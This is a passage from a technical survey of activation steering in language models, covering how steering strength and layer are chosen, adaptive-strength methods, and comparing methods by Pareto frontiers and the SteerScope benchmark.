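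The post attributes the different shapes to the models' architectures, but a comparison of two models with one formality vector each can't show whether the cause is architecture, training or the quality of the vectors. The curves may also be more alike than the post suggests, since the useful range seems to end on both models where the output stops being coherent. The models differ more clearly in how strong an edit they tolerate. At 0.284 of the norm, Qwen's accuracy fell to zero on both MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, while Llama's fell from 0.58 to 0.36 on MMLU and from 0.56 to 0.37 on the mathematics problems.

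A flat curve can result from a bad vector as well as from a model that resists steering. In the same test, formality on a third model, Mistral-7B, hardly changed at any strength. But when bamdad recomputed the formality vector from different subsets of the examples, the results did not agree on a direction, with cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 between them. The sentiment vector on the same model was stable, with a cosine of 0.95, and it worked. The flat formality curve therefore came from a meaningless vector and is no evidence about the model.

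An effect can also fall while the text remains coherent. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) calls this a "mode switch" if it meets three conditions. Outputs typical of the feature must be at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, fewer than 10% of outputs may be degenerate, and the text must be less than twice as surprising to the unedited model as normal text. A limit on damage alone would then put the end of the useful range too high, so the evaluator also has to check that the effect still meets the required minimum.

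### Sharp thresholds behind a smooth average

Nearly all of these curves are averages over prompts, and an average can change gradually even if every prompt responds abruptly. Suppose an edit works on the first of five prompts at strengths from 5 up to 7, on the second from 6 up to 8, and so on to the fifth, from 9 up to 11. Below a prompt's range the edit has no effect, and at the upper end or above it the text collapses.

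| α | No effect | Works | Collapsed |
|--|--|--|--|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 7 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 9 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Every prompt has a strength that works, but no single strength works on more than 40% of the prompts. Averaging over prompts also makes the useful range look wider than it is for any one prompt. At each strength from 5 to 11, a 2.2-fold range, at least one prompt succeeds, but for a single prompt the highest working strength is only 1.2 to 1.4 times the lowest.

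In general, the success rate at strength α is

success(α) = F_low(α) − F_high(α)

where F_low is the share of prompts that have started to respond by α and F_high is the share that have collapsed. The slope of the average curve depends on how widely the thresholds are scattered and reveals nothing about how sharp each one is.

An average over prompts can change smoothly with strength because each prompt responds gradually, or because the prompts have sharp thresholds at different strengths. An evaluator can tell which by sampling many answers to the same prompt at closely spaced strengths. If the prompt has a sharp threshold, nearly all its answers will change at about the same strength. Louapre's results fit scattered thresholds, because at a given strength some prompts gave good answers and others failed completely. But the answers were sampled at random, so part of the variation may be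 chance. Fan and colleagues also found larger differences between concepts than between prompts, so tuning the strength for each concept should already remove much of the scatter from an average over concepts.

### Setting the strength for each input

If prompts have different thresholds, researchers can compute a separate strength for each input instead of choosing one compromise for all of them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave rules for doing this to future work, but other researchers have built several.

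Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a strength for every token and layer. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and reduce them to fewer dimensions. They then measure how far an edited activation lies from the centre of this group, relative to the group's spread in each direction. The rule is to take the largest α that satisfies

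d(h + αv) ≤ d₀.₉₅

where d is this distance and d₀.₉₅ is the distance within which 95% of the group lies. In one dimension, suppose the group is centred on 10 and the limit allows a deviation of 4, so the permitted region ends at 14. If v has length 1, an activation at 4 gets an α of 10, one at 12 gets 2, and one at 15 gets −1. If no α brings the activation into the region, the rule picks the one that brings it closest.

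Vogels and colleagues compared the method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method, on six models and three open-ended tasks. The method had the best average rank for correcting unwanted answers but ranked third of the four in perplexity. A fixed strength can fail when it is set too high. On a refusal task with Llama-3.2-1B, a strength of 1 corrected 73% of the unwanted answers, but a strength of 1.5 corrected only 5%.

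The evidence that adapting the strength beats a well-chosen fixed one is weaker. On the refusal task, a fixed strength of 1 corrected slightly more answers than the adaptive method on two models and clearly more on a third, and it had lower perplexity on all six. The adaptive method's largest gains came on a task about preferring immediate rewards. For Gemma-2-2B on that task, the adaptive method's average strength over layers and tokens was 0.33, against 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1, and a fixed strength of 1.5 matched the adaptive method. Vogels and colleagues tried no other fixed values, so part of the gain may come from a higher dose.

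A poorly calibrated adaptive rule can also do worse than a fixed strength. MERA, an adaptive rule, uses a threshold that Vogels and colleagues set using a collection of spam messages. On the refusal task with Gemma-2-2B, MERA corrected 1% of the unwanted answers with a perplexity of 18.1, while a fixed strength of 1 corrected 93% with a perplexity of 6.9.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, keep a global strength but multiply it by a gate between 0 and 1. For an added vector, the edit becomes

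h ← h + g(h)αv

The gate g is a probe at each layer that estimates how much a token's activation resembles those from unwanted text. In the main test, it was trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. A token that looks toxic receives nearly the full edit, and an ordinary one receives almost none.

They then chose, for each method, the strength with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. With a difference-of-means vector, the toxicity scores were:

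| Model | No edit | Edit without gate | Edit with gate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate also lowered toxicity on all three models when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues combined it with two other steering methods. This is good evidence that the gate raises α_high when the evaluator measures damage on unrelated text. Neither Wikipedia nor MMLU tests the steered answers, so the results are not evidence that those answers stay coherent at higher strengths.

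In an example with a harmless concept, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, using a global strength of 1 without the gate and 2 with it. A fairy tale about an old man and his sons turned into talk of programming without the gate but continued normally with it. With the gate, however, a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas led to nonsense about the monkey living in a computer file. The gate protected the unrelated prompt but still allowed a very strong edit on the relevant one.

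The method also needs a linear probe that can separate unwanted text from neutral text, and an additional set of neutral examples. If the probe learns nothing useful, its output stays near 0.5 for every token, and the result is an ordinary fixed edit at about half strength. Users still have to choose the global strength.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) draws the strength from a probability distribution that depends on how similar the steering vector is to a concept vector for the prompt. In tests on Qwen3.6-27B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that a uniform edit lost coherence at higher coefficients, while two alternative methods moved the activations much less. A smaller movement at the same coefficient is a lower dose, so a fair comparison has to use settings at which the methods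 produce the intended behaviour equally strongly.

Fan and colleagues still search over strengths, but they reduce the computation enough to repeat the search for every prompt. They trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether an edit will be too weak, successful or too strong. It recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for under-steered. For each prompt, they rank all the strengths by predicted chance of success, then generate full answers in that order until the judge model accepts one. With up to 20 attempts, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of a full search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The procedure requires a judge for every answer. Each attempt is another chance to pass, so part of its advantage over a single fixed strength may come from trying more often.

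## Searching over layer and strength together

A strength that has no effect at one layer can make the text incoherent at another, so evaluators have to search over layer and strength together.

### Why depth changes the effect of a coefficient

Activation norms usually grow with depth, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. An added vector of fixed length is therefore smaller relative to the activation at later layers. Stating strength as a fraction of the activation norm removes this source of difference between layers.

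The fraction does not correct for the computation that follows the edit. In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 4 passes through 28 more layers, which can amplify it, suppress it or turn it into something else, while an edit after layer 30 passes through only two. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured Gemma-2-2B's sensitivity to edits by nudging its activations in random directions and dividing the change in the output logits by the length of the nudge. On arithmetic prompts, this sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. Growing norms may explain part of the fall, since a nudge of a given length disturbs a longer activation less.

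Edits work much better in some layers than in others, even when researchers use norm-relative strengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* used such strengths, and its edits worked best in the middle layers. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, steered three models towards eight personality tendencies, such as introverted thinking, and scored the models' answers to a questionnaire. The most effective layers were roughly 5 to 18 on Llama-3.1-8B, 6 to 15 on Qwen3-8B and 9 to 16 on Gemma-3-4B. Edits to later layers had much less effect, perhaps because too few layers remained to turn a general tendency into particular answers.

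### Low strengths early, higher strengths late

*CLaS-Bench* tests edits that make a model answer in a different language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and a judge model rates its relevance and coherence. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with difference-of-means vectors of length 1, an α of 1 was enough to score above 80% in early layers. Later layers needed a larger α, and 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong edits severely damaged coherence in early layers but not in late ones. On AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues found that as strength increased, the concept score peaked and then fell in earlier layers but kept rising in later ones.

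*CLaS-Bench* suggests that later layers store language in a more modular way, so an edit there disturbs everything else less. But its α is a raw coefficient, so the pattern could come at least partly from activation norms that grow with depth. An α of 5 may be large relative to the norm in an early layer but modest at layer 20. Repeating the sweep with strengths set relative to the norm would help separate the two explanations.

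The best layer and strength also differ between models. On Aya-Expanse-8B, the best setting for the same type of vector was layer 4 with an α of 10, both earlier and stronger than the best setting on Llama. The two models reached similar scores, 83.1% for Aya and 84.5% for Llama.

### Full grids, coarse scans and pilots

The most thorough search tests every combination of layer and strength. For the *Typhoon* project, an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B writes an endless sea story, the researchers tested all 28 layers at 8 strengths, or 224 settings. At each setting, they started from ten passages of Joseph Conrad's novella and steered the model towards calm and towards storm, producing 4,480 continuations in total. A probe scored each continuation for storminess, and a language model rated its coherence from 1 to 5. The coherence rating was needed because the probe could give a garbled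 passage a top score for storminess.

The researchers discarded settings with an average coherence of 2.5 or less. From the rest they kept eight that covered the scale from calm to storm in even steps. These averaged 3.5 for coherence, while Conrad's own passages averaged 4.9.

A full grid shows how layer and strength interact, but it leaves few samples for each setting. Each of the 224 settings had only 20 continuations, so some probably looked good by luck. The grid also tested single passages, whereas the installation feeds the model its own output for hundreds of steps. In runs of 529 steps, a judge model classed 58% of passages as degenerate when the system chose among the eight settings at each step, and 50% without steering. Much of the degeneration therefore came from the length of the run, an effect that a grid of single passages cannot measure.

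Zai and colleagues saved computation by searching in two stages. They first scanned every layer at seven strengths in each direction, from 0.005 to 1 times the norm, with five runs per setting. They then chose one layer and tested 15 strengths in each direction, with 30 runs per setting. For a 32-layer model, this takes at most 2,240 + 900 = 3,140 runs per tendency, whereas testing every layer as finely would take 28,800. They stopped increasing the strength once fewer than 80% of runs produced a readable answer sheet. This rule is sound only if an even stronger edit would not bring that share back up to 80%.

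Zai and colleagues looked for a band of neighbouring layers that all did well and chose a layer inside it, rather than taking the layer with the highest score. Five runs per setting give noisy results, and choosing this way makes it less likely that one lucky result decides the layer.

Their criterion was the gap between the highest and lowest questionnaire scores at a layer, so lowering a tendency counted as much as raising it. Most of the gap came from lowered scores. No score rose by more than 10.8 points on a scale of 100, and on Llama the highest score for introverted intuition came at a negative strength. A layer chosen this way may work poorly for someone who only wants to raise the tendency.

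Their results also show why a coarse scan needs a wide range of strengths. On Gemma-3-4B, the highest and lowest scores all came at strengths of 0.05 of the norm or less, while on Llama some came at 0.5. A grid that began at 0.05, like the one for the *Typhoon* project, would have missed most of Gemma's range.

The approach that takes the least compute is to fix the layer after a small pilot. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) built a writing tool with sliders that steer the style of a draft. They tested six layers on four prompts, with three style directions per prompt, for a total of 72 configurations. For each configuration, they generated one text at −1.5 times the norm and another at +1.5 times. A judge model checked that the two texts differed in the intended way, read fluently and still did the task.

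Mallavarapu and Gu found that no layer was best for every prompt and direction. Layers 18 to 24 gave the most consistent results, so they chose layer 21 as representative. They used a single layer to keep the edit simple and reproducible in the live tool. They set the range of strengths in a separate pilot and compared the layers at only one strength, so a layer where steering looked weak or made the text unstable might have worked better at a higher or lower strength.

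### How choosing the layer first can miss the best setting

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Each cell gives the effect and then the damage, both in per cent. The evaluator accepts up to 10% damage.

| Layer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 8 | 40 / 5 | 55 / 25 | 30 / 70 |
| 16 | 25 / 2 | 50 / 8 | 60 / 30 |
| 24 | 5 / 0 | 20 / 2 | 70 / 9 |

Suppose the evaluator compares the layers at α = 2. Layer 8 does too much damage, and layer 16 has a larger effect than layer 24, so the evaluator chooses layer 16. The evaluator then sweeps the strength at layer 16 and finds that α = 2 is the best acceptable strength, with an effect of 50%. But the evaluator never tests layer 24 at α = 4, which has an effect of 70% with acceptable damage.

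Comparing the layers again at α = 2 does not help, because layer 16 is still the best acceptable one. Starting at α = 1 is worse, since it leads to layer 8 and an effect of 40%. The evaluator finds the best setting only by comparing layers at α = 4, and cannot know this in advance.

A layer-first search can pick the wrong layer whenever the best acceptable layer depends on the strength. If one layer were best at every strength, comparing layers at any strength where at least one layer is acceptable would find it.

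Norm-relative strengths can reduce the problem. If the norms at layers 8, 16 and 24 were 10, 20 and 40, α values of 1, 2 and 4 would each be a tenth of their layer's norm. Comparing the layers at that fraction would give effects of 40%, 50% and 70%, all with acceptable damage, and the evaluator would correctly choose layer 24. In real networks the layers also differ in ways the norm does not capture, so it is safer to try several strengths at each layer, as Zai and colleagues did.

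### Predicting the layer before a sweep

Billa tries to predict the right layer to edit from the unedited model, using the logit lens. This applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The test prompts have one-token answers, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". For each layer, Billa computes the lens accuracy, which is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score, and then chooses the layer where it peaks. The method requires no training, and Billa estimates that it takes about 30 times less compute than trying every layer of a 32-layer model.

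To test the rule, Billa added difference-of-means vectors at each layer and measured how much the probability of a target word rose. Across layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and this rise was between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the model and type of prompt. Both quantities tend to increase with depth, which inflates the correlation. On Gemma-2-2B, the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51.

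The rule did much better than the common practice of editing the middle layer. In one demonstration on Gemma-2-2B, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Given the prompt "Big Ben is located in", the model steered at layer 22 answered that it was in the heart of Paris, while the same steering at layer 13 didn't change the text. But Billa compared the layers at only one coefficient, so a larger coefficient might also have worked at layer 13.

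Always editing the second-to-last layer was almost as good as using the lens to choose the layer. On Gemma-2-2B, it achieved between 79% and 100% of the best layer's effect across five types of prompt. The lens rule achieved over 99% on all five, but only when the last layer was excluded. Otherwise, it selected the last layer for geography prompts, where the edit had about 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

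Lens accuracy also helps predict whether a concept can be steered at all. In each of five models, the peak lens accuracy for a concept correlated strongly with the largest rise in the target word's probability (0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts with two possible answers each). Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

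To take damage into account, Billa defines efficiency as

efficiency = rise in the target word's probability / KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts

For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the days of the week, efficiency on Gemma-2-2B was 1.31 at layer 24 and zero at the middle layer. Across concepts, peak lens accuracy correlated with efficiency on three models (0.63 to 0.65), so concepts that are easier to steer also tend to give more effect for the same damage.

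But this ratio depends on strength. Halving the strength of a weak edit roughly halves its effect but quarters the KL divergence, so the efficiency roughly doubles. An edit with a rise of 0.10 and a divergence of 0.04 has an efficiency of 2.5. At half strength, it would have a rise of about 0.05, a divergence of about 0.01 and an efficiency of about 5.

The ratio can therefore be high for edits that do almost nothing. In Billa's data, a vector for odd and even numbers raised the target word's probability by only 0.006, yet its efficiency was 3.4. A vector for continents had a similar efficiency, 3.3, but raised the probability by 0.198. Comparing layers or concepts at strengths that produce the same effect would avoid this problem.

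The lens rule applies most directly to edits that should change the next word. On Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero throughout the first 16 layers for all five types of prompt, so the rule always selects a late layer. But for personality edits, Zai and colleagues found that late layers worked worst.

The accuracy of an ordinary trained probe is an even less reliable guide to choosing a layer. Billa's probes were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but editing the early layers had no effect. For the sequence prompts, editing the layer with the most accurate probe gave a rise of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. The storm probe for the *Typhoon* project was also about equally accurate at all 28 layers, but the effect of steering varied widely between layers.

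### Changing the number of edited layers

Evaluators can also vary how many layers they edit. If they add the same αv after each of k layers, the edits add up to kαv in the residual stream, before accounting for how the layers in between change them. A strength of 1 at each of 12 layers, as in the tutoring experiment by Fawzi and colleagues, can therefore be a much larger dose than a strength of 1 at a single layer.

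For some edits, the number of layers gives finer control than the scale factor. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) emphasises the instructions in a prompt by multiplying the attention keys of those tokens by α. Keys help determine how much information each token passes to later ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was stable for α from 10 to 100,000, and the share of output tokens changed by the edit levelled off at about α = 100. This is probably because attention weights sum to 1, so once a few tokens hold nearly all the weight, a larger factor changes little.

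Kang and Kim therefore control the strength through the number of edited layers. When they fixed this number for the whole text, editing one or two layers improved instruction following slightly, while editing many made it much worse. Their method, DIRECTER, chooses the number again for each token. It starts by editing all 32 layers and finds the edited model's most likely token. If the unedited model gives that token less than half the probability of its own most likely token, DIRECTER halves the number of edited layers and tries again. If every number fails this test, it leaves the token unedited.

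On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, DIRECTER raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%, more than editing any fixed number of layers did. Part of that advantage comes from adapting to each token, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer count. Two edits to the same number of layers can also be different doses, because the choice of layers matters. DIRECTER first drops the layers with the least influence on the model's activations. Dropping layers in random order gave 80.2%, and dropping the most influential ones first gave 79.0%.

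This advantage of layer count over scale may not extend to added vectors. Multiplying keys by a larger α soon stops making a difference, but an added vector αv keeps growing with α, and its effect levels off only when it dominates the activation. Below that point, α allows finer adjustment than the number of layers, which changes only in whole steps.

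## Comparing methods by their Pareto frontiers

A sweep produces two curves for each method, efficacy against strength and damage against strength. These curves are hard to compare across methods whose strengths have different units. Evaluators can remove the strength axis by plotting each tested setting as a point, with efficacy on one axis and damage on the other. Doubling the length of v and halving every α changes the original curves but leaves these points in place.

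### Dominance and the frontier

One setting dominates another if it has at least as much efficacy and no more damage, and is better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of tested settings that no other tested setting dominates. On AXBENCH, the learned method ReFT-r1 followed a Pareto-optimal path as its strength increased.

Suppose a sweep of two methods, A and B, gives these results:

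| Setting | Efficacy | Damage | Settings that dominate it |
|--|--|--|--|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | none |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.10 | B2 |
| A3 | 1.1 | 0.30 | none |
| A4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | A3, B3 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | none |
| B2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | none |
| B3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | A3 |

The joint frontier consists of the unedited model at (0, 0) and the edits A1, B1, B2 and A3. A4, method A's strongest edit, is past the point where A's effect peaks. It has less effect than A3 and does twice the damage, so it is not on the frontier. Neither method is better throughout, because the gentlest and most effective edits on the frontier come from A and those in between come from B.

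### Why a weighted sum can miss a frontier point

Many evaluators combine the two measures into one score:

score = efficacy − w · damage

The weight w sets how heavily damage counts against the score. With the settings above, A3 has the highest score when w is below 1.4, B2 when it is between 1.4 and 8.3, and A1 when it is between 8.3 and 15. Above 15, the unedited model does.

B1 is on the frontier, but no weight w gives it the highest score. It scores higher than A1 only if 0.4 − 0.05w > 0.3 − 0.02w, which requires w < 3.3, and higher than B2 only if 0.4 − 0.05w > 0.8 − 0.08w, which requires w > 13.3. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer, convex edge of the plotted set, and B1 is not on that edge. At B1's efficacy of 0.4, the straight line from A1 to B2 has a damage of 0.032, while B1 has a damage of 0.05.

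B1 can still be the right choice for an evaluator who refuses any damage above 0.06, because it is the most effective setting left once B2 is ruled out. But if only averages matter, applying B2 to a random fifth of the prompts and A1 to the rest is better than using B1, since it gives an average efficacy of 0.4 with an average damage of 0.032.

### Matched efficacy, crossing curves and areas

A simple way to compare two methods is to ask how much damage each does at the same efficacy. The tested points rarely line up, so the evaluator has to interpolate between them or, better, run the missing strengths. Straight-line interpolation gives:

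| Efficacy | Damage of A | Damage of B |
|--|--|--|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The curves cross at efficacies of about 0.48 and 0.88. B does less damage between these values, and A does less outside them, so which method is better depends on the efficacy at which they are compared. They can't be compared at an efficacy of 1.1 because B never reaches it.

The hypervolume condenses a whole frontier into one number. With two measures it is an area, and the evaluator has to fix a worst damage level, R, as its boundary. Take R = 0.6. Method A can reach any efficacy up to 0.3 with a damage of 0.02, any efficacy up to 0.7 with 0.10, and any efficacy up to 1.1 with 0.30. Its hypervolume adds up the margins below R:

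0.3 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.494

The same calculation gives 0.478 for B, so A is slightly ahead. With R = 0.3, however, A scores 0.164 and B scores 0.188. The ranking depends on R because part of A's advantage is at high damage. Hypervolume also favours methods with denser sweeps, since an extra setting can enlarge the area but never shrink it.

### Five ways to apply the same vector

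A matched comparison depends on which quantity the evaluator matches. Aparin and Gaintseva matched methods on the concept score, the cosine between the edited activation and v. For each model and dataset, they computed one difference-of-means vector and applied it in five ways:

| Method | What is the same for every token | Keeps the activation's length |
|--|--|--|
| Plain addition | The added vector | No |
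| Addition, then rescaling | The added vector | Yes |
| Addition up to a target | The final concept score | No |
| Rotation up to a target | The final concept score | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | The angle | Yes |

Two of the five methods have a target and set each token's score directly. For the other three, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the α or the angle that gave the same score on average. They tested scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, always editing three quarters of the way through the network. Of the four datasets, one covered truthfulness, one covered toxicity and two covered sentiment. They then plotted the improvement on each task against the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

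Addition up to a target achieved high task scores with low perplexity. Rotation up to a target was more effective at moderate doses, with the highest task score already at a target of 0.5, but its perplexity rose steeply at high doses. For the same target, both methods leave the activation pointing in the same direction, so only its length can explain the difference. If h starts at right angles to v, addition to a score of γ multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is a 5% increase at a score of 0.3 and 40% at 0.7. Rotation keeps the length fixed, so at 0.7 it shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to v to 71% of its original size.

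To test the role of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a score of 0.7 and then made them 20% longer. Perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. They suggest that a longer activation can hold both the concept and the rest of the context. Perplexity may also fall because later layers rescale their input but add their output to the unscaled stream, so the same output changes a longer activation less.

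Keeping the length fixed doesn't fully explain the differences between methods. Rescaling after plain addition made little difference, and at high doses, rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity far more than rescaled addition did. Rotation and rescaled addition both keep the length fixed and had the same average concept score, but they distribute the edit differently over tokens.

The concept score is a dose inside the model, and methods with equal doses were not equally effective. Comparing perplexities at a concept score of 0.5 would have missed that rotation up to a target had a higher task score. Plotting task improvement against perplexity accounts for this difference. However, perplexity in this study was measured on fixed passages, not on the steered answers.

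### How luck puts points on the frontier

Measured points contain sampling error, and a frontier selects the points that look best. Suppose 14 strengths all have the same true efficacy and the same true damage, with independent errors in the two measurements. The sweep will still show a frontier. Sort the points from least to most measured damage. The k-th point is on the frontier only if its measured efficacy is the highest of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number of frontier points is therefore

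1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.3

On average, the highest measured efficacy will be about 1.7 standard errors above the true value. Testing more settings increases this overestimate, because each setting adds another chance of a high measurement due to noise.

For each of four models and seven behaviours, and for both directions of steering, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect among those that kept the losses on three benchmarks within a budget, then repeated the measurements on held-out questions. Across the 109 distinct edits chosen, the average effect fell only from 0.125 to 0.124 on a probability scale, so luck in the selection had contributed little to the measured effect.

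The damage results replicated less well. With a damage budget of 1 percentage point, 24 combinations of model, behaviour and direction allowed an edit, but only 9 passed the retest on both effect and damage. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed.

Raj notes that the failures at the 1-point budget may partly reflect a cautious test, since an edit passed only if the lower end of a confidence interval stayed within the budget. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an edit changes the outcome on 5% of 1,500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, and the interval extends about 1.1 points below the measured change. This harmless edit would pass a 1-point budget only if it happened to show a small gain.

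### SteerScope

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present SteerScope, a test suite that compares methods by their whole trade-off curves, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They ran 23 methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Nineteen edit activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

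GPT-4o-mini scored efficacy from 0 to 2, based on how clearly each answer expressed the target concept. The evaluation covered 500 concepts with ten everyday instructions each, but only 20 concepts for full fine-tuning. Most of the activation methods ran at 14 strengths.

Eleven measures covered damage:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, both rated by GPT-4o-mini
- accuracy on MMLU, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), on SuperGLUE (language understanding), on easy mathematics problems and on IFEval
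- two measures of social bias
- the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and the rate at which the model refused harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the eleven results with equal weights. A composite damage of 0.10 could therefore come from a loss of 10% of the range on every measure, or from a loss of 55% on two measures and none on the other nine.

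The main baseline was a prompt that another language model had written for each concept. On both Gemma models, no activation method achieved higher efficacy than this prompt without causing more composite damage. One of the strongest activation methods was A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and a gate that adapts the strength to each token. At the strength with the best balance of concept, relevance and fluency, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with composite damage of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger, with composite damage of 0.12.

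The prompt does not dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly. An evaluator who needs more of the concept than the prompt produces has a reason to use A-PSR. Methods that learn their edit by training generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction from averages or take one from an autoencoder.

Some of these comparisons are close, as the figures for separate measures show. The losses below are for the larger model on English prompts from the suite's cross-lingual test. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

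| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|--|--|--|--|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR dominates RePS, ReFT-r1 and the difference of means. It would also dominate HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate its vectors, if HyperSteer did not score 0.01 better on fluency. The more damage measures an evaluator keeps separate, the more easily a poor setting can avoid being dominated because it is slightly better on one of them.

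The two prompts also trade off concept gain against relevance. The fixed prompt, which told the model to bring in the concept even where it made no sense, produced the largest gain in the table but also a large loss of relevance. A prompt's wording therefore acts somewhat like the strength of an edit. SteerScope tests only two wordings, so the full frontier for prompting may be better than these two points show.

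### Damage below zero

Some weak edits in SteerScope improved measures they were not meant to affect, which counts as negative damage. A setting with negative damage and a positive effect dominates the unedited model, so the frontier no longer starts at (0, 0).

To check whether any small disturbance would help, Yang and colleagues reversed the steering directions and reran MMLU on the smaller model. The gains disappeared or turned into declines. The declines suggest that the direction matters, since luck could explain a gain that only disappeared. The reweighting theory also predicts declines when the loss has a nonzero slope at zero strength. They ran the check on one benchmark and one model, so it does not establish what caused the other gains.

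### Do the equal weights decide the result?

Averaging eleven measures hides disagreement between them. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each measure separately, the rankings agreed fairly well on the larger model but less well on the smaller one. They suspect this is because the smaller model fails many questions even without an edit, which makes damage from an edit harder to detect.

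The rate of refusing harmless requests was the clearest exception. Its ranking correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. One likely reason is that a model that rambles about the concept no longer refuses anything, so damage to its answers can look like an improvement on this measure.

Another evaluator might reasonably care much more about mathematics than about bias, or the reverse. To test whether such preferences would change their main result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. For each set, they recomputed the composite damage and checked whether any other method had both higher efficacy and lower damage than the prompt written for the concept. The table gives the share of draws in which none did.

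| Distribution of the weights | 2B model | 9B model |
|--|--|--|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

This is a strong answer to the objection about weights, and it also answers much of the objection that the scales are not comparable. For example, a model that scores 60% on a four-option exam can lose only about 35 points before it is guessing, whereas fluency can fall by its whole range. Rescaling a measure has the same effect as changing its weight, and the result holds under nearly all such changes. The suite contains no method that beats the prompt on efficacy and on all eleven damage measures, because such a method would have beaten it under every set of weights.

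The percentages measure how often the prompt remains on the frontier, which a setting with very little damage does easily. They are not probabilities that prompting is the better choice. Random weights also cannot correct for sampling error or for side effects that all eleven measures miss.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison fixes other choices that could favour some methods. All the single-layer methods edited layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one. Yang and colleagues chose this layer because three of the methods had been trained and tested there. Some of the others might have a better frontier at another layer. Each point on a curve also averages over concepts that all receive the same strength.

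### What averaging over targets hides

Suppose method P scores 80 for steering anger at a strength of 0.3 and 20 at 0.6, and these scores are reversed for fear. Method Q scores 60 in all four cases. If both emotions use the same strength, P averages 50 and Q averages 60. If each emotion uses its best strength, P averages 80. Q is therefore higher on the curve averaged over both emotions, but anyone who can tune each emotion separately should prefer P.

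*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows a reversal of this kind when steering three models towards seven emotions. Its plots average over the emotions at each strength, and in them a method based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, lies well below the ordinary difference of means. Its main results use the best acceptable strength for each emotion, and there the principal-component method is ahead on two of the three models, with 64.7 against 58.6 on Llama and 63.1 against 61.9 on Qwen. The principal-component method gains more from separate tuning because its best strength varies more between emotions.

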